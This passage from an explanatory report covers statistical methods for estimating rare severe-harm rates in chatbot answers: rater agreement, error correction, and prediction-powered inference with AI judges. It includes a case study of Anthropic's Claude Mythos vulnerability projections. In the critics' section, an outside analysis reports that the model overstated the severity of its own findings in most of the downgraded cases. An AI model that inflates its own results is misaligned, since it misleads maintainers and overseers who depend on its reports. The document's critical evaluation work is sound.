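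Some studies collect only one rating per answer, so they have no ratings to combine. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, collected answers from four chatbots to 222 patient questions, mostly in late 2024, and assigned one physician to each question. The physicians found between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. How strict each physician was may have affected these rates, but the comparison between chatbots is more reliable because the same physician graded all four answers to a question.

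### Agreement beyond chance

*Percent agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same grade. Two raters who seldom say "severe" will agree most of the time even if they grade at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If one rater marks a share *a* of the items severe and the other marks a share *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below it. On a widely used scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

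*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing grades, and to scales with more than two levels:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

For yes-or-no grades, *D*ₒ is how often two grades for the same answer differ, and *D*ₑ is how often any two grades differ, whichever answers they belong to. In the invented table, *D*ₒ is 20% and *D*ₑ is 35%, so two experts grading the same answer agree 80% of the time, but alpha is only 0.41.

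Rare severe cases widen this gap. In each row below, two experts grade 100 answers and agree on 94 of them.

| Both say severe | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 3 | 3 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 92 | 94% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 94 | 94% | −0.03 |

In the last row, each expert would report a severe-harm rate of 3%, yet they never flag the same answer as severe. For severe harm, kappa's drop in such data seems mostly justified. In the middle row, the experts flagged eight answers between them and agreed on two, and those eight determine the rate. Some statisticians regard the drop as a defect of the statistic. In its notes on evaluating AI agents, The AGI Company cites a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti on the problem and advises against reading a low kappa as poor grading without knowing how common each label is.

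The same thing can happen when harm is the common label. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) simulated therapy clients who try to draw harmful replies out of AI counsellors. A language model scored the severity of each dialogue from 1 to 5, and 2 or more counted as harmful. To check these scores, two experts independently judged 100 dialogues as harmful or not. The model agreed with one expert on 86.8% of dialogues (kappa 0.33), with the other on 80.0% (kappa 0.39), and with a combined standard that required both experts to say "harmful" on 77.9% (kappa 0.34).

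The published percentages imply that the first expert called 82 of 91 dialogues harmful, after Lee's team excluded neutral verdicts. A rater that labelled every dialogue harmful would have agreed with this expert 90% of the time, more often than the automated rater did, but its kappa would have been zero. The automated rater correctly labelled four of the nine dialogues that the expert considered harmless. Lee's team describe the results as strong alignment. That is fair for detecting harmful dialogues, of which the automated rater caught at least 91% under each standard, but the check provides little evidence that it can identify harmless ones. The second expert called 67 of 90 dialogues harmful, so the two experts' harm rates were 90% and 74%.

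### Correcting a rate for rater error

Agreement statistics don't say how far grading errors have moved a rate. For that the hospital needs the raters' sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp).

Let *p* be the true severe-harm rate. The raters correctly mark a share Se × *p* of all outputs as severe, and wrongly mark a further (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*). The *apparent rate*, the one they would report, is the sum:

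*A* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)

Suppose the true rate of severe answers is 1%, and the raters have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, which would be impressive for a judgement this difficult. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are severe, and the raters catch 90 of them. They also wrongly flag 3% of the other 9,900, which is 297 answers. They therefore report 387 severe answers, or 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. Of those 387 labels, 297 (77%) are wrong. False alarms far outnumber the 10 misses because 99% of the answers are not severe.

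Solving the equation for *p* gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

*p* = (*A* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the figures above, the formula gives (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 1%. Epidemiologists use it when they classify people as ill or healthy with an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, 2026) shows how to combine it with corrections for other kinds of bias. The hospital could therefore weight its sample first and then correct for rater error.

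The weak point of the correction is specificity, which has to be estimated. Suppose the hospital adds 100 answers that it knows to be harmless to the raters' pile, and they flag 3. The estimated specificity is then 97%, and the corrected rate is 1%. The corrected rate would be 2.1% if they had flagged 2, and −0.2%, which is impossible, if they had flagged 4. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. At the lower end the corrected rate is 3.6%, and for any false-alarm rate above 3.9% it is negative. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no severe answers to almost the full apparent rate.

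To estimate the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, the hospital would need about 4,500 answers that it knew to be harmless. Errors in sensitivity change the corrected rate much less when harm is rare. If sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 1.1%.

Having several experts grade each answer can help when correction fails. If three experts with the same error rates grade every answer and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote cuts false alarms to about 0.3% of harmless answers and the apparent rate to 1.2%. But a vote can't remove errors that the experts share, such as those from training on the same outdated guideline.

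To determine whether an answer is harmless, the hospital could ask a larger panel. Or it could collect at least three grades per answer and use a *latent class model*, which estimates the true rate and each rater's errors from the pattern of disagreement. The model's simplest version also assumes that raters' mistakes are unrelated.

### Preventable deaths in hospitals

Medical researchers had a long debate about disagreement among expert raters before chatbots existed. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year. Such estimates come from doctors who read the records of patients who died and judge whether better care would have saved them. In the 2001 *JAMA* paper *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors*, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer examined how much that judgment depends on which doctor reviews the record.

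Hayward and Hofer had 13 or 14 internists (accounts differ) review 111 deaths at seven US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, which produced 383 reviews. The number of reviews per death varied widely. According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), the internists rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. Hayward and Hofer then adjusted for the variability of the ratings and for how long each patient would probably have lived anyway. They estimated that with optimal care, 0.5% of the patients would have survived for three months or more in good cognitive health. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that in almost every case where one doctor blamed an error for the death, most of the other reviewers disagreed.

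The fall from 6% to 0.5% combines a correction for unreliable ratings with a stricter definition of a preventable death. Lucian Leape, who helped write the Institute of Medicine's report, objected to the definition. *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001) argues that an error matters however ill the patient was, and that the purpose of studying errors is to protect the next patient. Leape also objected that 6% of the 111 deaths is only seven patients, that elderly veterans don't represent the country, and that only 29 of the deaths had more than two reviews. The 6% was close to the 8% in one of the studies behind the institute's estimate.

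A later re-analysis by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, including Hofer, separates the two changes by using the same 383 reviews without the three-month condition. A single review had a reliability of 0.23, which means that real differences between deaths explained 23% of the variation in ratings. Differences in strictness between reviewers explained another 17%, and the remaining 60% was inconsistency from one review to the next. In 33 of the 383 reviews (8.6%), the reviewer rated the death probably or definitely preventable. After they removed the noise, the researchers put the share of deaths in those two categories below 1%. In a British set of 191 deaths, the reliability was 0.27 and the share in those categories fell from 9.3% of reviews to under 1% of deaths.

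So the drop doesn't depend on the three-month condition, which Leape mainly criticized, although his criticisms of the American sample still apply. The drop happens for the same reason as in the Rogan–Gladen example. If most deaths were not preventable, random errors move many of them up into the "probably preventable" category, and there are few preventable deaths to move down.

The adjusted figure is the share of deaths that a typical reviewer would put above a 50% chance of prevention. The American reviewers put the average chance at 12.4%. If every death had that chance, none would cross the 50% line, yet better care would have saved about one patient in eight. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues also reject that calculation, because they see no evidence that doctors' percentages do more than rank cases. The re-analysis is good evidence that noise inflated the count of "probably preventable"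 deaths, but it can't establish how many patients better care would have saved.

Unreliable ratings can inflate the estimated rate even with three reviewers per case. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) simulated reviews with the reliability found in such studies. A majority vote of three could overestimate the rate by 50% to 100%, compared with a standard such as 50 reviewers per case. They expect substantial overestimates whenever the true rate is below 20% and the ratings are this unreliable, unless the analysis adjusts for the unreliability. Most severe-harm rates for chatbots are below 20%.

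How many reviews are enough depends on the purpose. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.25, 12 reviews are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues suggest for a decision about a single death. *Ranking hospitals based on preventable hospital death rates* (2019), a review of 23 studies, found kappas between 0.10 and 0.50 for judgements of preventable death. It estimated that high-stakes decisions need 8 to 17 reviews per case when kappa is 0.35. An overall rate needs fewer reviews per case, because a statistical model can estimate the noise across all cases. The hospital could probably estimate its severe-harm rate from two or three grades per answer, but it should hesitate to tell the developer that a particular answer is severe based on so few grades.

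### The wording of the question

Even experts who agree perfectly can produce a misleading rate if they answered a different question from the one readers have in mind. Reviews by Hayward and Hofer's internists gave a rate of 22.7% when "possibly preventable" counted and 6% when it didn't. Physicians in Draelos's study called an answer unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it, with no minimum severity, so a possible rash qualified as well as a possible cardiac arrest.

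The Copilot experts rated the severity of harm regardless of its likelihood, which they rated in a separate question. They rated the likelihood of any harm high in 3% of cases, medium in 29% and low in 34%, and expected no harm in the other 34%. Three percent of the 140 ratings is 4, so at least 27 of the 31 ratings of severe harm or death came from experts who did not consider harm highly likely. If the survey had asked which answers were highly likely to cause severe harm, the same experts would presumably have chosen 3% or fewer.

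Both questions are reasonable, and a developer deciding which answers to fix first would want both ratings. However, the abstract gives the 22% but not the 3%, so most readers will never see the lower figure.

Raters can also misunderstand a question that looks clear. In three of the British reviews, the reviewer called a death "definitely" preventable and then put the chance of preventing it at 5% or lower. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues caught these contradictions because they had asked for the same judgement in two forms. A chatbot study could do the same with little extra effort.

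### Disagreement as information

Everything above assumes that each answer has a correct grade and that experts sometimes miss it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues dispute this for mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Three psychiatrists used the same rubric and instructions to rate 360 language model responses on eight factors. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. On one factor, agreement was worse than chance (alpha = −0.20). The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about suicide and self-harm, and least on responses about ADHD.

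In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent way of working. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such grades produces a compromise that matches nobody's clinical view, and they want developers to preserve the disagreement and learn from it. If they are right, these cases have no true grade, so sensitivity and specificity are meaningless and the Rogan–Gladen formula has no true rate to estimate.

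In one of the dialogues that most divided the experts in *MHSafeEval*, a client says that overdosing isn't really dangerous, and the AI counsellor observes that the client doesn't seem too concerned and asks why. One therapist might read this reply as a sensible open question, and another as tacit agreement with a dangerous belief.

Three psychiatrists are too few to show that the profession divides along these lines, and people can usually give coherent reasons for their ratings after the fact. Other studies have found better agreement. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), human raters reached substantial agreement on responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria that clinicians had helped to write. But the raters were not specialists, so they may have agreed on how to apply the criteria without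 having any view on the harm. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that licensed clinicians reached consensus on chatbot conversations about suicide through a rigorous coding process, but that such consensus is hard to achieve.

Agreement also tends to be better when raters describe a text than when they predict its consequences. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) had two doctors rate how clearly 240 chatbot responses told the patient to see a professional. Their kappas were between 0.58 and 0.76, even though they held no calibration meetings. Those kappas give partial credit for near misses, which makes the agreement look somewhat better.

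HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a particular criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly 82% of the variation in grades was specific to the case or random, and differences in strictness explained only 2.4%. Replacing a few harsh or lenient raters would therefore hardly have reduced disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

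Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This is some evidence against the idea that experts mostly disagree over hard medical questions, though missing context explained only about 3% of the variation. When its experts disagree, the hospital could therefore tell them the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines, and ask them to grade the answer again. If they then agree, missing facts caused the first disagreement.

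If the experts still disagree, one combined rate hides a difference that a safety decision may depend on. In the invented table, the strictest of the seven experts could have called 8 of the 20 answers severe and the most lenient only 2. Publishing those rates, 40% and 10%, alongside the combined 22% would show readers the range. The hospital would still need to choose before grading which rate decides whether patients get the chatbot. Otherwise, anyone who wants to launch it could cite the most lenient expert.

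## Extending expert grades to outputs nobody reviewed

Random sampling gives the hospital a valid severe-harm rate, but it doesn't use the answers the experts didn't read. An automated rater could label all of them at little cost. The hospital can't just count the flags, though, because a rater with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would flag 3.9% of answers when the true rate was 1%. Statisticians have developed several ways to combine a few expert grades with many automated labels. These methods can save a lot of expert time when harm is common, but when it is rare they save little, and their intervals can be badly wrong.

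### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The automated rater labels every output, 1 for severe and 0 for not severe. Experts then grade a random subsample. The estimate is the average automated label plus the average difference between the expert and automated labels in the subsample:

estimated rate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)

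The first sum runs over the *N* outputs with only an automated label *f*, and the second over the *n* outputs that also have an expert grade *y*. Because the second term uses the differences *y* − *f*, it lowers the estimate if the automated rater flags too many outputs and raises it if the rater misses severe ones.

The estimate has no bias however bad the automated rater is, provided that the experts' outputs are a random draw from the target population and nobody used their grades to build the rater. A bad rater only makes the interval wider. The variance is

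σ²(*y* − *f*)/*n* + σ²(*f*)/*N*

where σ²(*y* − *f*) is the variance of the differences and σ²(*f*) is the variance of the automated labels. With thousands of automated labels the second part is tiny, so precision depends on how often the expert and the automated rater disagree. The 95% interval has the same form as the Wald interval. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

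### When disagreements are few

Suppose the hospital's chatbot has now given 10,000 answers, and the automated rater flags 3% of them as severe. Experts grade 200 answers drawn at random. They find no misses and three false flags, which are harmless answers that the rater flagged as severe.

The difference between expert and automated label is therefore −1 for three answers and 0 for the other 197, an average of −1.5 percentage points. The estimate is 3% − 1.5% = 1.5%. The variance of the differences is 0.015 × 0.985, or about 0.0148, and that of the automated labels is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0291. The standard error is

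√(0.0148/200 + 0.0291/10,000) ≈ 0.0088

The 95% interval is 1.5% ± 1.7 points, or about −0.2% to 3.2%.

The rate can't be negative. It also can't be zero if the 200 answers included about six flagged ones, as one would expect, because the experts then confirmed three of them as severe. Like the Wald interval for one severe answer in 20, the method fails because it uses a bell curve to describe an average that depends on very few observations, here three.

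The upper limit is more worrying for safety. The experts read about 194 unflagged answers and found none severe, so by the rule of three there could still be about 150 severe answers among the 9,700 the rater didn't flag. A single miss in the subsample would have raised the estimate from 1.5% to 2%. If the rater had missed 50 severe answers in total, a random sample of 200 would include none of them about 37% of the time. If the experts and the rater had agreed on every answer in the subsample, the interval would have been 2.7% to 3.3%, because the differences between their grades would have had no measured variance.

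In this example the automated rater didn't help. The expert grades alone, with three severe answers out of 200, give the same estimate of 1.5% and a Wald interval that is the same to one decimal place. Half of the rater's flags were false, so the differences between its grades and the experts' grades varied as much as the expert grades themselves.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with unhelpful raters by adding a weight λ (lambda):

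estimated rate = average expert grade + λ × (average automated label on ungraded outputs − average automated label on graded outputs)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the automated rater. The analyst calculates the weight that minimises the estimated variance, so in large samples the result is essentially never less precise than expert grades alone. For the hospital, the best weight is about 0.5, which narrows the interval to about 0.3% to 2.7% without any new evidence about misses. The experts found none in the 200 answers they graded, but the narrower interval is calculated as if there were none in all 10,000.

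### Correcting through the rater's error rates

Another approach estimates the automated rater's sensitivity and specificity from the expert grades and puts them into the Rogan–Gladen formula from the previous section. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out an interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. The variance of the corrected rate *p* is approximately

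[*A*(1 − *A*)/*N* + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *A* is the share of outputs the rater flags, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of outputs the experts graded as harmless and severe. When *p* is small, most of the uncertainty again comes from specificity. For small samples, the method also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, as the Agresti–Coull interval does.

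The hospital's rater caught all three answers that the experts graded as severe, which is weak evidence of perfect sensitivity. Adding these imaginary observations changes three out of three to four out of five. The table compares the methods for the 200 graded answers, assuming that the rater flagged six and was right about three.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Expert grades alone, Wald | −0.2% to 3.2% |
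| Expert grades alone, Clopper–Pearson | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.2% to 3.2% |
| Same, with the best weight | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| Lee, Zeng and colleagues | 0% to 4.1% |

All five start from an estimate of 1.5%. For a safety decision, the Clopper–Pearson interval from the expert grades alone is the one to trust here.

The method of Lee, Zeng and colleagues has an advantage when the graded outputs have a different severe-harm rate from the target population. Suppose the hospital reuses an older graded set in which half the answers were severe, with a rater that has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. On the old set, the rater flags 46.5% of answers and the experts flag 50%, so prediction-powered inference adds 3.5 points to the rater's rate on new answers. If the true rate in the new answers is 1%, the rater flags 3.9% of them, and prediction-powered inference gives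 an estimate of 7.4%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 1%, because it corrects the flagged rate using only the rater's sensitivity and specificity.

But those error rates have to hold for the new answers too. If the old set contained mostly blatant errors, such as tenfold overdoses, the rater's measured sensitivity would be too high for subtle ones. The same problem arises when evaluators use one graded set to correct the rates of several chatbots. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against doing this unless evaluators can justify it.

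#### Constraining the error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative intended to stop a small graded subsample from producing implausible error rates for the automated rater. The method estimates the failure rate, the rater's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate by finding the combination that makes all the observed labels, expert and automated, most probable. The sensitivity and false-alarm rate must stay within ranges calculated from the expert grades, by default 75% credible intervals with a uniform prior. With few grades, these ranges are wide and barely constrain the estimates, but they narrow as grades accumulate.

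The constraints reduce the variance but can introduce bias. If a range excludes the true error rate, collecting more data won't remove the resulting bias. At the hospital's 1.5%, a one-point error in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimate about 66 times as much as a one-point error in the assumed sensitivity.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe responses from a language model. The mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) was up to about 9% lower than with tuned prediction-powered inference and similar methods, roughly the improvement that 10% more expert grades would bring. A version that first grouped outputs by the automated rater's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to about 40% more grades. The gains were largest when expert grades were scarce.

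These gains are useful, but they concern the estimate's typical error, and a hospital also needs an upper bound it can trust. The method uses the same expert grades to set the ranges and to estimate the rate, and Shen and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover this reuse. For the hospital's 200 answers, an equal-tailed range for sensitivity would run from 59% to 97%. The method would then at least assume that the rater misses something, but the estimate would still be about 1.5%.

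### How many expert grades a rater can save

The saving depends on the correlation *c* between expert and automated labels. For the best-weighted version of prediction-powered inference, the variance in large samples is

(variance with expert grades alone) × (1 − *c*² × *N*/(*N* + *n*))

With unlimited automated labels, *n* expert grades are therefore worth *n*/(1 − *c*²). A squared correlation of 0.5 halves the number of grades needed.

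The correlation falls as severe harm becomes rarer, even if the rater's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because false flags start to outnumber correct ones. The table shows this for a rater with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

| True severe-harm rate | Squared correlation | What 200 expert grades are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | about 790 |
| 5% | 0.53 | about 420 |
| 1% | 0.20 | about 250 |
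| 0.1% | 0.03 | about 205 |

This rater saves the hospital three quarters of the expert work when the severe-harm rate is 20%, but almost none when the rate is 0.1%, which is where random sampling works worst.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proposed a general limit in the title of their 2025 conference paper, "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", which *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) cites. They are concerned with evaluation at the frontier, where no available judge is better than the model it judges. The 20% row above exceeds twice the data only because it assumes a much better rater than those judges.

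Correcting for the automated rater's error rates can produce an estimate with higher variance than using expert grades alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derived the conditions under which their corrected estimate has lower variance. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the graded subsample is large, both must be at least 85% when the true rate is 50%. The minimum rises to 89% at a true rate of 20%, 96% at 5% and 99% at 1%.

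They then checked seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None met the condition, so human votes alone would have given a more precise estimate, though the strongest judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met the condition. How much a judge helps therefore depends on the task as well as the judge, so a hospital has to measure it on its own answers.

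Xu and Sun (2026) report in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that the gains from the tuned method are often small in practice. They attribute this to uneven label quality, because an automated rater can be reliable on some outputs and misleading on others, yet the method applies one overall weight to both. They propose using the automated labels only where they are informative. The hospital might use them for wrong doses, which are easy to check against a reference, and leave omitted warnings to the experts.

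### When the 95% is far from 95%

All these intervals rest on assumptions that evaluators can easily break. Rarity alone made intervals moderately less reliable in an experiment in *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent, and simulated an auditor who could check 2.5% of the transactions. A random draw of that size contains between five and six frauds on average. The 95% intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true rate in 92.1% of 1,000 simulations, the same share as intervals from plain random sampling.

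Three other methods also used the model's predictions to choose which transactions to check, favouring those with uncertain predictions. Their intervals contained the true rate in only 63% to 82% of simulations, even though they spread half of the selection probability evenly over all transactions. Wu's team suspect the cause was frauds that the model confidently classed as legitimate. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so these methods seldom selected them. A sample that misses all of them gives too low an estimate and too narrow an interval. The medical equivalent of such a fraud could be a dangerous chatbot answer that is fluent and confident.

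Intervals can fail more badly when outputs are related. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested the tuned method on frames from broadcasts. Intervals that treated frames from the same broadcast as independent contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of simulations. Accounting for the clusters raised that share to between 93% and 95% in every setting but one, where few broadcasts had labels. The hospital would face the same problem if its 10,000 answers came from 100 questions, because the automated rater would probably make the same mistake on every version of an answer.

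Evaluators can also use the same expert grades twice without noticing, first to fit a predictor and then to correct it. In simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) that reused labels this way, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 58% of the time when a tenth of the data had labels. With a predictor fixed in advance, the intervals kept their coverage even when the predictor was crude. *Cross-fitting*, which fits the predictor on one part of the labels and corrects it on another, brought coverage back to near 95% once a fifth of the data had labels. If the hospital's staff rewrite the automated rater's prompt until the rater agrees with the 200 expert grades, they need new grades to correct it.

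### Thousands of vulnerabilities from 198 reports

A public dispute about software security in 2026 centered on the same kind of extrapolation. Anthropic withheld its AI model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic had it search open-source software, report each suspected vulnerability and rate its severity. The model was therefore both the system under test and the automated rater of its own findings. Human specialists checked the reports, but far more slowly than the model produced them.

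On 7 April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published Anthropic's first figures in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this agreement held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

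Anthropic published a larger review on 22 May. By then, the model had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical, and reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 1,587 of these (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities. A public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives later counts, which also cover other Claude models and every level of severity.

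| Date | Reports reviewed | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 198 | Reviewers gave exactly the model's severity rating | 89% |
| 22 May | 1,752 rated high or critical | The vulnerability was real | 90.6% |
| 22 May | The same 1,752 | It was real and of high or critical severity | 62.4% |
| 2 November | 6,376 of 37,966 candidates | The vulnerability was real | 94.2% |

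#### Why the April interval was no guide to May

The 95% Wilson interval for a rate of 89% in 198 reports is 84% to 93%. The relevant figure six weeks later, 62.4%, is more than 20 points below that range. The interval accounts only for random error, so it could not have indicated a gap this large.

The April and May percentages measure different things. In April, a report that the model rated critical and the reviewers rated high counted as a disagreement. In May, such a report counted as a success, which made the May test easier. The May test was harder in other ways. It covered only reports rated high or critical, which could fail if the reviewers gave them a lower severity, and it counted false reports as failures. The April post gives no separate count of false reports among the 198. Agreement about a low-severity bug would have raised the April percentage without adding to the number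 of severe bugs.

The reviewed reports were also not a random sample. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they sent the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers first, and the dashboard describes the same priority for critical- and high-severity bugs. The types of bug may have changed as well. The April post mainly described memory errors, which are easy to confirm because automatic tools can detect them when the program runs. The model presumably went on to find flaws that take more judgement to confirm.

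#### Bounds on the May projection

The identification bounds from the Copilot study apply here too. In May, 4,450 of the 6,202 findings had not been reviewed. Reviewers had already confirmed 1,094 others, so the total number of valid findings was between 1,094, if none of the unreviewed ones were valid, and 5,544, if all of them were.

If the 1,752 reviewed findings had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the total would have been about 3,750 to 3,990. That range is narrow, so the projection depends almost entirely on whether the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. Reviewing the most severe findings first probably makes the confirmed share too high, because a finding rated critical still counts if it is downgraded one level, while one rated high does not.

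But "thousands" is a much weaker claim than "nearly 3,900", and better supported. For the total to reach 2,000, only about 20% of the unreviewed findings need to hold up, a third of the rate among the reviewed ones. The total would fall below 2,000 only if selection were very strong.

The projection also leaves out any severe vulnerabilities that the model underrated or missed. The model had rated another 16,817 findings medium or low, and some of those could be more severe than their ratings. The reviews did not cover code in which the model had found nothing. The 3,900 is an estimate of how many severe vulnerabilities the model had correctly identified, and the software may contain many more.

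The November figure of 94.2% counts real vulnerabilities of any severity, so it can't be used to test the projection. The closest earlier figure is the 90.6% from May. Of the 37,966 candidates, 31,590 were still unreviewed, so the valid total was somewhere between 6,009 and 37,599. The 94.2% also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls it one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches are slow to appear. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported vulnerabilities.

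#### The critics

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security ten days after the first figures, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the 89% "impressive, but incomplete." They argued that nobody could tell whether the published successes were representative without knowing how often the model's unfiltered output mistakenly flagged sound code.

In the May review, about 9% of the reviewed high and critical reports were false, a low rate for such work. But a second run of the model had already filtered those reports by checking whether each bug was real and interesting. The false-alarm rate before filtering is still unknown. That rate matters for judging the model's raw ability, but a maintainer who receives the reports cares more about the rate after filtering.

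The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of severe vulnerabilities relied on just 198 manual reviews. A random sample of 198 would have been enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about five points. The more serious questions are which 198 reports the contractors saw and whether agreement on severity was the right thing to measure.

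Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a later analysis by Echo, a software supply chain company. Echo examined 27 of the model's findings that had received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and compared the model's severity ratings with those from independent scoring and the affected maintainers.

| Severity | Model's rating | Independent scoring and maintainers |
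|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27, and the model's rating was higher in 13 of those. Exact agreement was 48% (95% interval 31% to 66%), far below the 89% from April. Only one of the model's eight critical ratings stayed critical. In two of the downgrades, the maintainers noted that an attacker would already need privileged access. Severity depends on how people install and protect the software, which is hard to tell from source code.

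The 27 findings aren't a random sample either. They had gone through disclosure and received a public entry by late May, and they weren't scored by the contractors who reviewed the 198. Maintainers may also have a reason to play down flaws in their own software. The comparison is good evidence that the model overstated severity in these cases, and it fits the May review, in which 493 of the 1,587 real vulnerabilities were less than high severity. But it can't provide a correction factor for the other findings. Echo said something similar about validity, that the reports sent for review were unlikely to be a random draw and that a rate of about 91% might mainly describe the best candidates.

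#### Anthropic's wording and its ledger

Anthropic's best defence is that it stated the condition on which its extrapolation depends. In the April post, it acknowledges that it can't be certain the remaining vulnerabilities are high or critical, and introduces the extrapolation with "if these results hold consistently for our remaining findings". In the May update, it bases its projection on "our current post-triage true-positive rates" and gives the counts needed to recalculate it. Few of the medical studies discussed earlier make their extrapolation so easy to check. However, the same April passage opens with the sentence people would repeat, an unqualified claim that Anthropic had "identified thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities".

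The dashboard also includes a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry starts as a *hash*, a short code calculated from the details of a finding. Anyone can recalculate the code once Anthropic publishes the details, so the company can't change a finding afterwards without being caught. After a report has gone to the maintainer, the ledger also shows the model's severity rating next to the outside firm's. The ledger lets readers check individual claims, but it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it provides no evidence about the quality of the other candidates.

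A small random sample would have provided that evidence. In May, Anthropic could have kept reviewing the most urgent reports first and added 200 chosen at random from the 4,450 without a review, increasing the number of reviews by about 11%. If about 62% of those 200 had been confirmed, the 95% interval for the total number of confirmed reports would have extended about 300 above and below the estimate. With the May data alone, the lowest and highest possible totals are 4,450 apart.

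## Severe-harm rates and release thresholds in developers' reports

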